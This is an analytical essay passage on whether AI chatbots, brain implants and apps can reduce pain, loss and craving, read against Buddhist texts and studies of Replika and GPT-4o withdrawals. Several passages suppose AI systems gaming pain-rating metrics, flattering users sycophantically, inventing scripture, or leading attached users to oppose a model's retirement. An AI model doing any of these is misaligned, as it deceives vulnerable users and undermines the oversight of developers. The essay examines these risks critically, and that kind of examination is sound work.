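A smaller Stanford study, which Sanders (2026) describes in *Personalized brain stimulation can ease chronic pain* as a case series of three patients, supports the mapping step. According to Origo's *Megtalálhatják a fájdalom ellenszerét az agyban* (2026), a Hungarian news report, all three had severe facial pain, and researchers tried stimulating different parts of their brains over three days. One patient got no significant relief from any setting. The other two improved, and one of them, a woman in her forties, received four permanent electrodes and still felt better six and twelve months later. A case series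 has no comparison group, so it can't rule out the effect of expectation, although expectation alone seems unlikely to relieve pain for a year when other treatments had failed.

Spinal cord stimulators use a simpler loop. When a patient bends or lies down, the distance between the electrode and the cord changes, so the same current has a stronger or weaker effect. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes newer stimulators that measure how the cord responds to each pulse and adjust the next one to keep the response steady. These devices act on nerve activity, which an instrument can measure, change and measure again.

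That makes the engineering easier, but a steady nerve response doesn't show how much the patient hurts, because the device may be holding it at a level that doesn't help her. *Early outcomes with a flexible ECAP based closed loop*, a study at seven Australian sites, therefore gave patients periods with the loop on and off, without telling them the order, and asked which they preferred. A preference is still a self-report, but the patient doesn't have to rate her pain as a number.

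### Therapy by chatbot

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change thoughts and habits that prolong distress. A woman with back pain may think that every twinge means further damage, stop walking, and become weaker and more worried. A therapist would help her test that belief and start walking again. A chatbot can try to do the same in conversation, without changing anything in her back.

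Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, treats distress that doesn't come from bodily pain. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested it on 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), 106 people used the chatbot and 104 waited for access. Therabot prompted users every day for four weeks, and for the next four weeks they could use it without prompts. They sent 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it during the first four weeks.

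Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth reports average reductions among users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. Part of these reductions might have happened without Therabot, since people often sign up for a trial when they feel at their worst.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while users have something that answers them at any hour. Heinz and his co-authors call for a comparison with an active treatment.

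Later trials have made some of these comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone (*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, 2026). Depression fell in both chatbot groups compared with the questionnaire group, and the therapy chatbot was not significantly better than ChatGPT. In a trial reported in ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), distressed university students who used a conversational AI for 12 weeks had lower anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy.

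Reviews of multiple trials find that chatbots have a moderate effect on depression, but the reviews differ on anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies of depression and finds that users ended up 0.40 standard deviations better than the comparison groups. Across eight studies of anxiety, the difference was practically zero. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, which covers university students, finds almost the same benefit for depression and a similar one for anxiety, compared with groups that received little or nothing. It finds no reliable advantage over groups that also had a program to talk to, though this result rests on only two comparisons.

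So chatbots probably relieve some people's depression, but the particular therapy may matter less than having a patient listener. If the only aim is to reduce mental pain, this is hardly a problem as long as the relief lasts, though it is one for anyone selling a specialized chatbot.

The evidence on chatbots for bodily pain is thinner. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management* reviews five trials, four of which tested chatbots that followed fixed rules. One of the five found a significant improvement in pain severity, while another found no effect on its main outcome, how well people could work.

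Solace is a generative chatbot developed in Toronto specifically for chronic pain. Slepian, Buryk-Iggers and colleagues (2026), in *A Therapeutic Conversational Agent (Solace) for Management of Chronic Pain*, studied whether patients found it acceptable and easy to use. *Book of Abstracts*, a collection of conference summaries, reports that 175 people talked to it for 25 minutes, rated it highly and improved on measures taken before and after. There was only one short session and no comparison group, so the improvement could easily have come from spending a pleasant half-hour.

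Some of these tools aim to help people live with pain rather than reduce it. Wysa for Chronic Pain teaches pain acceptance. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a plan for testing the app, describes this as admitting that one has pain, "giving up unproductive attempts to control pain", and working towards a satisfying life anyway. Users of another app, Paindrainer, log their activities and pain for eight days. According to *Cost savings and quality-of-life gains*, the app then plans a balance of activity "with an acceptable level of pain". If either app works as intended, a user might do much more in a day and still rate her pain as high as before.

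### The two arrows

In SN 36.6, translated into English as *The Arrow*, the Buddha uses a simile of two arrows to separate pain from the distress people add to it. He says that ordinary people and trained disciples both feel pleasure, pain and neutral feeling, but that when pain touches an ordinary person, he grieves, laments and beats his breast. He feels "two pains, physical & mental", as if shot with two arrows, while the trained disciple feels only the physical pain.

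The Secular Buddhist Network essay identifies the second arrow with craving and hatred. In the discourse, however, the second arrow is mental pain, and resistance to the pain is described separately. In Nyanaponika's wording of the *Sallatha Sutta*, the ordinary person experiences "a bodily and a mental feeling". Both arrows therefore belong to painful suffering, the first form of dukkha. A chatbot that calms someone's despair about her back is still addressing this form, even if its methods are psychological.

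In the discourse, the ordinary person next turns to sensual pleasure because he knows no other escape from pain. A tendency to passion then underlies his pleasure. The trained disciple has another escape, because he understands how feelings arise and pass away and what is attractive and dangerous about them.

The difference matters for an AI system meant to reduce distress. Two apps might each lower a patient's distress score from eight to three. One helps her watch the pain come and go without resisting it, while the other distracts her with videos chosen to hold her attention. The second app gives her the escape the Buddha describes, and she may find it harder to put the phone down. It would then have reduced her painful suffering but increased her craving.

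A Chinese version of the discourse shows more clearly that the two arrows are independent. In Dharma Pearls' *The Related Discourses*, a trained disciple may suffer pain so great that it kills him, and still only the bodily feeling arises. On this view, someone's response can change without the pain first becoming bearable. None of the chatbot trials comes close to testing such a strong claim.

### Intensity, unpleasantness and grief

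The arrows resemble a distinction pain scientists make. In a 2018 paper, Shirvalkar and his colleagues divide chronic pain into bodily, emotional and cognitive parts, each with its own signals in the brain. Andre Machado, a neurosurgeon at Cleveland Clinic who did not take part in the San Francisco trial, describes the three parts as what people feel, how they understand it, and how they process "the emotion of it, the suffering". Edward Chang, one of the trial's senior researchers, says one aim was to reduce suffering, if not the pain itself.

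Researchers can ask a person to rate separately how strong her pain is and how unpleasant it is. If training changes only her response to the pain, the unpleasantness rating should fall while the strength rating stays the same. If both fall, the training may have changed the sensation as well, or she may be using the scales differently.

The strength and unpleasantness of a sensation don't correspond to the first and second arrows. The first arrow is a painful feeling in the Buddhist sense, so it is already unpleasant before anyone grieves over it. A strong sensation also needn't be painful, since some people enjoy the burn of very hot curry.

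At least three things therefore need to be measured: how strong a sensation is, how unpleasant it is, and how much someone grieves or worries about it. A man with a burned hand might rate these eight, seven and nine. If he stops worrying that he will never play the piano again, his worry score falls, though the burn may feel as unpleasant as before. If the burn itself also bothers him less, his unpleasantness score falls too, and some of the first arrow has gone along with the second. A single question about pain combines all three, so it can't show which arrow a treatment has removed.

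### When a lower score is misleading

Therapy that changes how a person responds to pain can also change what her pain ratings mean. After a month of learning that pain need not stop her from living, a woman might honestly give a four to a sensation she used to call a seven. She may be suffering less, but the sensation might be the same. A woman who has grown fond of her chatbot might also understate her pain to avoid disappointing it. Therabot's users rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

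A capable AI system given the task of lowering pain ratings could do so without reducing pain overall, even if nobody designed it to. It might ask about pain only after the person has had a nap or heard a joke, or respond a little less warmly to complaints.

Signs such as walking help to catch this, as long as the system is not also optimizing for them. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, a plan for a trial with 320 US veterans, describes a system that uses daily step counts to adjust therapy for back pain. If more steps lead the system to continue with an approach, it will learn to do whatever makes people walk more, which could include encouraging them to walk through pain. In a study of another program, summarized in *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management*, ten people with chronic back pain walked about five minutes more each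 day after receiving the program's recommendations, but the recommendations made no difference to their pain. Walking more may be worthwhile anyway, but a system that used steps to measure pain would have wrongly recorded that their pain had improved.

An AI system for pain therefore needs at least one measure it isn't designed to improve. In the San Francisco trial, the device responded to a brain pattern, so the step counts could still serve as a check.

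Real relief can also be harmful, because pain warns people of injury. Someone who can't feel a stone in his shoe may walk on it until his foot is infected. The danger is smaller with chronic pain, which is often no longer a useful warning. An implant might also leave useful warnings intact. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* cites brain scans in which the activity during chronic pain doesn't overlap with the activity during brief pain caused in a laboratory. A program trained on one patient's chronic pain might therefore not respond to the pain of appendicitis, and he would still feel it. But the implant might already be stimulating his brain to treat the chronic pain when the appendicitis starts, and the scans don't show whether that would dull the new pain too.

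Advising acceptance poses a similar problem for a chatbot. Giving up unproductive attempts to control pain is good advice, but a chatbot can't examine a patient, so it may be unable to determine whether seeing a doctor would be productive. In the Therabot trial, staff had to step in 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice, and 15 times over safety concerns, including talk of suicide.

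Better implants and chatbots might solve many of these problems, but people would still age and die, and the Buddha's first sermon calls both dukkha. In *The Arrow*, he describes the ordinary person as "joined with birth, aging, & death", whether that person's feeling is painful, pleasant or neutral. This would still be true of a patient whose implant worked perfectly, even if she aged in comfort and died without pain.

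## Can an AI system reduce the suffering of change?

A patient whose implant worked perfectly could still lose pleasures. Suppose she comes to love hill walking, and ten years later her knees give out. Dulling her grief would relieve painful suffering. To reduce the suffering of change, a system would have to act earlier, on the pleasure, the way it ends, or the craving that goes with it.

An AI system can probably protect some pleasures and make some endings gentler, but there is little evidence that this weakens craving. A system that supplies a pleasure also becomes something a person can lose. Some people have already lost AI companions, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

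### Protecting what people enjoy

In Buddhist texts, the fault lies either in the things people enjoy, which are fragile, or in people's craving for them. Better protection should help with the fragility. Aśvaghoṣa's prince turned away from pleasures because of old age, disease and death, so an AI system that cured diseases and slowed ageing would answer part of his objection, though he would presumably still object as long as people died.

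King Bhaddiya's fear looks easier to remove. Harris remarks that he might have slept soundly if "invincible magical golems" he controlled directly had protected his wealth. Some software already offers similar protection. A man who keeps the only photographs of his late mother on an old phone has good reason to worry about dropping it. A program that detects that the phone is failing and copies the photographs elsewhere removes the danger of losing them, and he can open the copies to check. Protecting the photographs therefore passes all three tests of a target.

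The golems are under the king's own control, which matters because a guard who takes orders from somebody else gives the king something new to fear. Most AI systems run on a company's computers, and the company can change or withdraw the systems.

Protection helps much less if the problem is craving. If pleasure feeds craving, a perfect supply of pleasure keeps the craving going. Bhaddiya might sleep soundly with golems guarding him and still want a second palace.

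Harris argues that the two complaints have a common source: people want permanence, and nothing in the world is permanent. An AI system could narrow this mismatch by making things last longer, but a person could also narrow it by no longer wanting them to last. Shantideva recommends the second approach. In the fifth chapter of his guide to the bodhisattva's way of life, he asks where anyone could find enough leather to cover the whole earth, and answers that leather on the soles of one's shoes has the same effect. The image was originally about anger, since the verse before it is about enemies, whom nobody can defeat one by one, but it applies just as well to pleasures that end.

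Shantideva compares training the mind to wearing shoes instead of covering the whole earth with leather. His argument depends partly on there being far too much earth to cover. AI might make it much easier to protect what people enjoy, and they need protection only against the losses they are likely to face. Someone whose main worry is losing her savings to fraud may do better with a good fraud detector than with years of meditation. But no amount of protection can completely prevent ageing and death, which everyone faces. Training or altering the mind would help, but that is a different task from protecting what it enjoys.

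### Whether good fortune wears off

Making a pleasure last is worthwhile only if people go on enjoying it. Psychologists call getting used to better or worse circumstances *adaptation*. If adaptation were complete, a system that improved someone's life would have to keep improving it for her to stay as happy as the first improvement made her.

*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, made this idea famous. It compared 22 people who had won large lottery prizes with 22 who had not. The winners were not significantly happier, and they took less pleasure in ordinary events such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. But a moderate gain in happiness can easily go undetected in a sample of 22, and nobody had measured how happy the winners were before they won.

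A much larger study had different results. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, published in 2020 by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, reports a survey of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the difference lasted over a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

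The Swedish result is good evidence that not every gain wears off, so an AI system that made people lastingly richer or more secure could plausibly make them lastingly more satisfied. The result is weaker evidence about pleasure, because a person can judge that her life is going well without feeling much pleasure at a given moment, and the effect on happiness was smaller than the effect on satisfaction.

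The survey also doesn't measure craving. A winner may be pleased with his life and still check the value of his investments every night, as Bhaddiya presumably worried about his treasury. Money also differs from a single pleasure because it pays for many things and protects against many losses, whereas people usually enjoy a favourite song less on its tenth play in an afternoon. A music service could space out the plays so that the listener enjoyed the song more reliably, but this wouldn't make him any readier to do without that pleasure.

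### Replika in 2023

Replika is an app that offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or spouse. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Chatbots that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, Luka allowed people who had joined before February to restore their original companions.

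*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it. Overall posting quadrupled, and positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60, though many of these were jokes at the chatbot's expense or fond memories of how it used to be. Posts containing phrases that suggest mental health problems rose from a total of 4 before the update to 63 after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts in each period.

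A program sorted the posts by emotion, so the researchers read 100 that it had labelled sad. Sixty-five plainly expressed sadness, and 40 connected it with the complete loss of the companion. The proportion of negative posts had not risen in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. The removal therefore probably caused the distress in these posts. It is much less certain how many users felt it, since contented people had little reason to write.

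De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those who read that their companion had become cold and rejected them rated their expected mourning at about 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. In another experiment, the imagined update made the companion more capable, able to talk with thousands of people and be deeply in love with hundreds of them at once. Users agreed that this was a technical improvement, but they rated their expected mourning at 40, compared with 14 for no change.

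Those users would have lost a companion that seemed to be theirs alone, even though the app would be working better than ever. An engineer who protected only the software would therefore miss much of what people feared losing.

### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people became attached to GPT-4o, the model it ran on from May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. After users protested, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

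*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, especially when they want a company to reverse a decision. In a Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), someone who had cried all morning asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

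*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzes a later and larger collection of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, about 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% mentioned users' rights. A post could give two reasons. These figures cover posts about the model, so they don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users missed it.

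The protest therefore mixed grief with complaints about losing a useful tool and about an unfair decision. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found stronger signs of loss after Replika's change than after the switch to GPT-5, including more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health. On both platforms, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to use such language.

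### Measuring many withdrawals together

The two cases drew unusual attention, so they may not be typical. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 occasions on which a company altered or ended an AI companion, and analysed Reddit discussions around 19 of them. They had over seven million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Their model separates a sudden jump on the day of a change from a gradual drift afterwards. For each outcome, such as expressions of anxiety, it has roughly this form:

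$$\eta_{it} = a_i + \beta_i t + \mathbf{x}_{it}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}_i + D_{it}\,(\theta_i + \psi_i t)$$

Here $\eta_{it}$ is the expected level of the outcome for change $i$ on day $t$, with $t = 0$ on the day of the change. The first two terms are the usual level, $a_i$, and the trend already under way, $\beta_i t$. The third term allows for wider shifts in mood, using posts from unrelated communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The last term starts on the day of the change, when $D_{it}$ goes from 0 to 1. In that term, $\theta_i$ is the jump and $\psi_i$ is the additional daily drift.

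After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. Stress then declined slowly. These increases are modest. If 1 post in 100 expressed anxiety before a change, about 1.1 in 100 did afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough to be compatible with no increase.

The kind of change mattered more. Changes that removed or severely limited something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or a form of intimacy, multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 and of loneliness by a further 1.35, compared with milder changes. Since Do and colleagues mostly included changes that had already provoked complaints, their results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update. The 14-day window also can't show whether anyone was still grieving in the spring.

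In all of these cases, a system gave people pleasure and a later change to the system caused them pain, much as the end of a holiday does. But people decide whether to go on holiday and usually know when it will end, while a company decides when an AI companion ends.

Companies may still have good reasons to change a companion. They made half of the 30 changes at least partly for safety or to meet legal or other outside rules. Character.AI, for example, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat amid legal pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a companion is bad for someone, keeping it running spares him a loss but prolongs the harm, just as fresh charcoal eased the leper's discomfort while making his sores worse.

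### Softening the end

The simplest way to make an ending hurt less is to warn people. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a warning before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached users. But in their own Reddit data, poor communication made no reliable difference to the initial jump in distress, though expressions of depression grew about 1.4% a day faster after badly announced changes. OpenAI gave notice before it finally retired GPT-4o, and Wu's count of posts still reached its highest level around the retirement date. Notice also gives people time to organize a protest, however, so the count is a poor measure of how much they grieved.

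Companies can also let people restore the old companion. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, this option lowered expected mourning from about 51 to 39 among people whose companion had turned cold, but raised it from 8 to 16 among those whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers suspect that the offer made the second group wonder whether something had changed. A system that keeps reassuring someone about a loss may similarly cause her to start thinking about it.

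*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of five Reddit communities, found that people who believed a change was reversible could become trapped in repeated attempts to fix their companion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, in which the company offered a definite way back. Without such an offer, someone may spend weeks rewording messages in the hope that the old personality is still there. A working restore button probably helps, but a vague possibility of recovery may be worse than a clear ending.

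Practical help also seems to matter. Do and colleagues checked whether each change came with help for users, such as a way to save conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or a farewell. Only 8 of the 30 changes did. Without such help, the odds of expressing loneliness jumped by about 49% more, although loneliness also fell faster over the following days. The number of changes is small, and the companies that provided help may also have differed in other ways.

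People who end the relationship themselves tend to show more closure, though they may also have been more ready to leave. Ending it by choice can still hurt. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who deleted an app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world, and who felt "empty" afterwards.

The same researchers suggest designing companions to have an ending. One design is a companion that looks like a small cloud, has a limited life and helps the user practise skills for human relationships before it goes. They found no major platform that had deliberately designed such an ending, and they offer their designs as starting points for discussion. The idea somewhat resembles the Buddhist advice to reflect that gain and praise are impermanent, since the user can't easily mistake the cloud for something that will last forever. But knowing that the companion will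 end can also strengthen craving, as often happens in the last two days of a holiday.

Even a gentle ending might leave craving as strong as before. In an earlier study of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, many users tried to recreate their companions on another platform. A system could copy a companion's memories and personality to the new platform overnight. This would spare the user grief but leave her as dependent on the new companion as she was on the old one.

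### Do attention-capturing systems speed up desire?

Companions are only one way in which AI supplies pleasure. In his essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI, Hershock is more worried about the systems that choose what people see online. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many digital platforms make money by capturing attention.
2. Captured attention produces data about what matters to each person, how she responds and how this changes.
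3. AI systems use the data to predict what she will want, and increasingly to shape it.
4. The platforms reward habits that keep her engaged, so her cravings grow stronger and one desire gives way to the next more quickly.

He calls this last effect faster "desire turnover". He also thinks it threatens the means of escape, because Buddhist practice begins with learning to direct one's attention. Without the freedom to direct their attention, he argues, people can't freely form intentions, and choice becomes indistinguishable from compulsion.

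The first two steps describe a familiar business. The fourth needs evidence, and Hershock gives none in his essay. *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, a 2024 paper by Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht, reports seven experiments on people who switch between videos or skip through them. Participants expected switching to relieve their boredom, but it made them more bored and less satisfied. This is close to Hershock's description, in which each video fails to satisfy and the next one looks more promising. The results were less conclusive for online articles and for people who weren't university students.

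In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use social media less for a limited time and found that their use stayed lower after the payments stopped. This suggests that using social media today increases the wish to use it later, as the Buddhist account of craving would predict. They estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. However, neither paper isolates the effect of AI, and people were switching between television channels long before algorithms chose their programmes.

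The people who wanted GPT-4o back kept asking for that one model for months, which is evidence against the idea that desires are generally turning over faster. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them, and many users complained that no equivalent existed. In Buddhist terms, this looks more like clinging than restlessness, but clinging is no better for the person.

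Hershock's claim therefore needs to be considered separately for video feeds and AI companions. Feeds of short videos may well make desires briefer, while companions seem to fix desire on a single thing. Both could strengthen craving, but they would cause different losses. Someone who watches two hundred videos in an evening doesn't mourn the end of each small pleasure, but she may lose the ability to be content with any of them. A system that counted only painful endings would not detect that loss.

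### Signs that appear before the loss

To prevent this kind of suffering, a system has to recognize it while the person is still enjoying herself. It can't rely on her mood to do this, because a contented user and a dangerously attached one may both be cheerful.

One available sign is how much she expects to mourn. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. The users expected to be as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, scoring both at about 75. But they expected to mourn the Replika more than the app, and more than anything else on the list except a pet. Asking only about disappointment would have missed this difference. The same team asked other users to show how close they felt to their companion by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. These users rated it as closer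 than a close friend, though not as close as a family member. Both samples came from online communities of Replika enthusiasts, so the scores are probably higher than an average user's.

The company can also look for risks without questioning users. Do and colleagues designed their risk factors so that a company could assess them before making a change. The company can check whether an update will remove something that sustains the relationship, whether it will affect children or people who are unwell, and whether users will have warning and help. These factors predict trouble for a group of users but can't identify the individuals who will suffer most.

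Expected mourning is still an imperfect sign of craving. A woman who would grieve for her dog may simply love him, and Buddhists disagree about whether even an awakened person is free of mental pain. How someone behaves while the pleasure is still available may be a better sign. If a companion app stops working for an evening, one user might read a book while another tries to log in every five minutes. A system could also look for escalation, such as a user who needs longer conversations each week to feel as satisfied. These signs seem reasonable, but the studies of withdrawn companions didn't test whether they predict who suffers most.

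Checking the result is harder still. If a user's expected mourning falls from 80 to 40, she may have become less dependent, or the companion may have become dull. A system could lower the score most easily by making the companion colder, since people mourn less for what they no longer enjoy. To tell which happened, someone would have to ask whether she still enjoys the conversations and see how she manages without them, perhaps during a week's break she has agreed to. If she enjoys them as much as before and hardly misses them during the break, her craving has probably weakened.

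## Can anything outside a person reduce conditioned suffering?

A user whose craving for her AI companion has weakened may still crave praise or continued life, and may still think of herself as one lasting person who owns her experiences. On the narrow reading, conditioned suffering ends only when all her craving ends, along with the ignorance behind it.

On the wide reading, no machine can reduce conditioned suffering in a living person, because a calm brain arises and passes away just as an agitated one does. A machine could perhaps help someone towards awakening, but her conditioned suffering would end only when she died, and nobody could check the result then.

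The narrow reading leaves more room for outside help, because teachers and machines can both affect a mind. If Buddhists are right that people can awaken, teaching probably helps some of them do so. No trial has shown that a chatbot or a brain device ends ignorance, and trials so far have mostly measured distress, mood and mindfulness.

### Directions to Rajagaha

The Dhammapada is a collection of verses attributed to the Buddha. In Access to Insight's *Attavagga*, verse 165 ends "Purity and impurity depend on oneself; no one can purify another." According to a note in IntraText's *Dhammapada*, the last few words have two meanings in Pali, that no one purifies another and that no one is purified by another. Students therefore have to do the work themselves, even if they have a teacher.

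In verse 276 of Access to Insight's *Maggavagga*, buddhas have a small role: "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way." According to the next three verses, a person turns away from suffering on seeing "with wisdom" that conditioned things are impermanent and unsatisfactory, and that nothing is a self. Seeing that these statements are true of one's own experience is harder than reading them, and nobody can do it for someone else.

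In *To Gaṇaka Moggallāna* (MN 107), an accountant asks the Buddha whether he trains monks in steps, the way accountants teach apprentices to count to a hundred. The Buddha says that a monk first learns to keep the rules, then to guard his senses, eat moderately, stay wakeful and be mindful in everything he does, before going somewhere secluded to meditate. When the accountant asks whether everyone who receives this training reaches nirvana, the Buddha answers that some do and some don't.

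The accountant asks why only some students reach nirvana, since nirvana and the path to it exist and the Buddha is there as a guide. The Buddha asks him to imagine two men who want to go to the city of Rajagaha. The accountant gives both the same directions, village by village, but one arrives safely and the other takes a wrong road. When the Buddha asks why, the accountant says he can't do anything about that, because "I'm the one who shows the way," and the Buddha says the same of himself.

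A machine could do a good deal within these limits. The accountant gives his directions once and never sees the traveller again, whereas a satellite navigation system corrects a driver as soon as he takes a wrong turn. The Buddha also did more than give directions. Earlier in the discourse he compares himself to a horse-tamer who gets a colt used to the bit before training it further. In SN 45.2, his attendant Ananda suggests that good friends are half of the spiritual life, and the Buddha replies that they are the whole of it.

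So these texts place the change in the person who awakens, but they don't settle how much someone else can do to cause it. In a simile from the discourse about the leper, a man blind from birth treasures a filthy cloth because a swindler has told him it is spotless. A doctor's medicine gives him sight, and he stops wanting the cloth. The medicine stands for the Buddha's teaching. A device that acted on the brain would be closer to literal medicine, and the simile gives no grounds for or against using one.

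### Amida's vow and the guru's transmission

Pure Land Buddhism, which has many followers in East Asia, allows much more outside help. It centres on a buddha called Amida in Japanese. According to its scriptures, he vowed before his awakening that people who sincerely called on him would be reborn in his Pure Land, where they would be sure to awaken. The Japanese teacher Shinran (1173–1263) thought people were too full of craving to free themselves. He taught them to rely on Amida's "other-power", and held that even their trust in Amida was Amida's gift.

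If Shinran was right, something outside a person can end their conditioned suffering, and the person contributes almost nothing. But this power comes from Amida's vow and the merit he built up over an immense time, and a machine has neither. Shinran didn't claim the power for himself. In the *Tannisho*, a record of his sayings, he denies having a single disciple because he thinks people call on Amida through Amida's working, not his. A chatbot could tell someone about the vow, as a friend or a pamphlet could. Shinran also expected people who trusted Amida to remain full of craving and anger until they died, so other-power would guarantee the end of conditioned suffering without removing it during this life.

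In Tantric Buddhism, which is most widespread among Tibetans, a guru performs an *empowerment*, a ritual that authorizes a student to do a practice and, in the traditional view, prepares her mind for it. In some lineages he also "points out" the nature of mind, with a few words or a gesture, when he thinks she can recognize it. She may then need years of practice to make the recognition stable.

Whether a machine could do the same depends on why the transmission works. Traditional teachers say that the guru must have received it from his own guru, in a line that goes back to a buddha, and should ideally have realized it himself. On this view, a machine outside that line could repeat the guru's words but would transmit nothing. Tibetan teachers disagree about whether a living guru can give the transmission over a video call.

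A sceptic might say instead that the transmission works because a well-timed remark makes the student notice something about her own experience. If so, who makes the remark matters less, and a machine that had talked with her for months might sometimes choose a good moment. A traditional teacher could reply that only someone with realization can recognize the right moment.

### Guidance from chatbots and apps

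Some machines already offer Buddhist guidance. In 2021, a team led by Seiji Kumagai at Kyoto University introduced BuddhaBot, a chatbot that answered questions with passages from early scriptures. A later version added explanations from ChatGPT. Such a system can offer guidance at any hour and answer the same question as often as a person needs.

A language model can also mislead people. It may invent a saying of the Buddha, and a beginner has no way to tell. A sycophantic model may also agree too readily that a user has made a breakthrough. A teacher who lives in the same monastery can see how a student behaves when someone takes the last of the rice, while a chatbot usually has access only to what she types.

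People may also be less willing to learn from a machine. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), by Joshua Conrad Jackson, Kai Chi Yam and colleagues, compared robot and human preachers in a Buddhist temple in Japan and a Taoist temple in Singapore. People found the robots less credible and showed less religious commitment after hearing them. This makes sense if listeners want a teacher who has practiced the teachings himself. A robot's lower credibility may matter less to someone who only wants to learn how to sit in meditation.

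Trials of meditation programmes show that guidance can make people feel better. Madhav Goyal and colleagues' *Meditation Programs for Psychological Stress and Well-being* (2014) reviewed 47 trials with 3,515 participants. The programmes reduced anxiety, depression and pain by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but the review found no evidence that they worked better than active treatments such as exercise or drugs. An app can have similar benefits. In a 2022 trial of 662 Wisconsin school employees by Matthew Hirshberg and colleagues, distress fell more in the group given a four-week meditation course on their phones than in the group without it, and some of the difference remained three months later.

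Lower distress is a reduction in painful suffering. It is weak evidence that conditioned suffering has fallen, because a person can become calmer and still believe just as firmly in a lasting self. Her calm might even strengthen that belief if she starts to think of herself as a calm person and dislikes anyone who disturbs her.

Changing what people believe about the self isn't enough either. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues questioned Tibetan monastics and several other groups, including Hindus and Americans. The monastics were the most likely to deny that a person has a lasting self, yet also the most afraid that death would destroy them. The researchers acknowledge that highly experienced meditators might answer differently. But if monastics who study non-self still fear annihilation this much, a clear explanation from a chatbot is unlikely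 to end anyone's ignorance.

### Aiming ultrasound at equanimity

Some researchers hope to shorten the training by acting on the brain. According to University of Arizona News' *Researchers explore the use of ultrasound to achieve mindfulness*, Jay Sanguinetti founded a laboratory with the meditation teacher Shinzen Young to study whether technology could help people gain the benefits of meditation. Young tells Tricycle that they are "democratizing enlightenment". In the same article, Sanguinetti is more cautious, asking whether they can measure a rise in equanimity, whether producing one is safe, whether it helps people learn mindfulness faster, and whether it is good for their behaviour.

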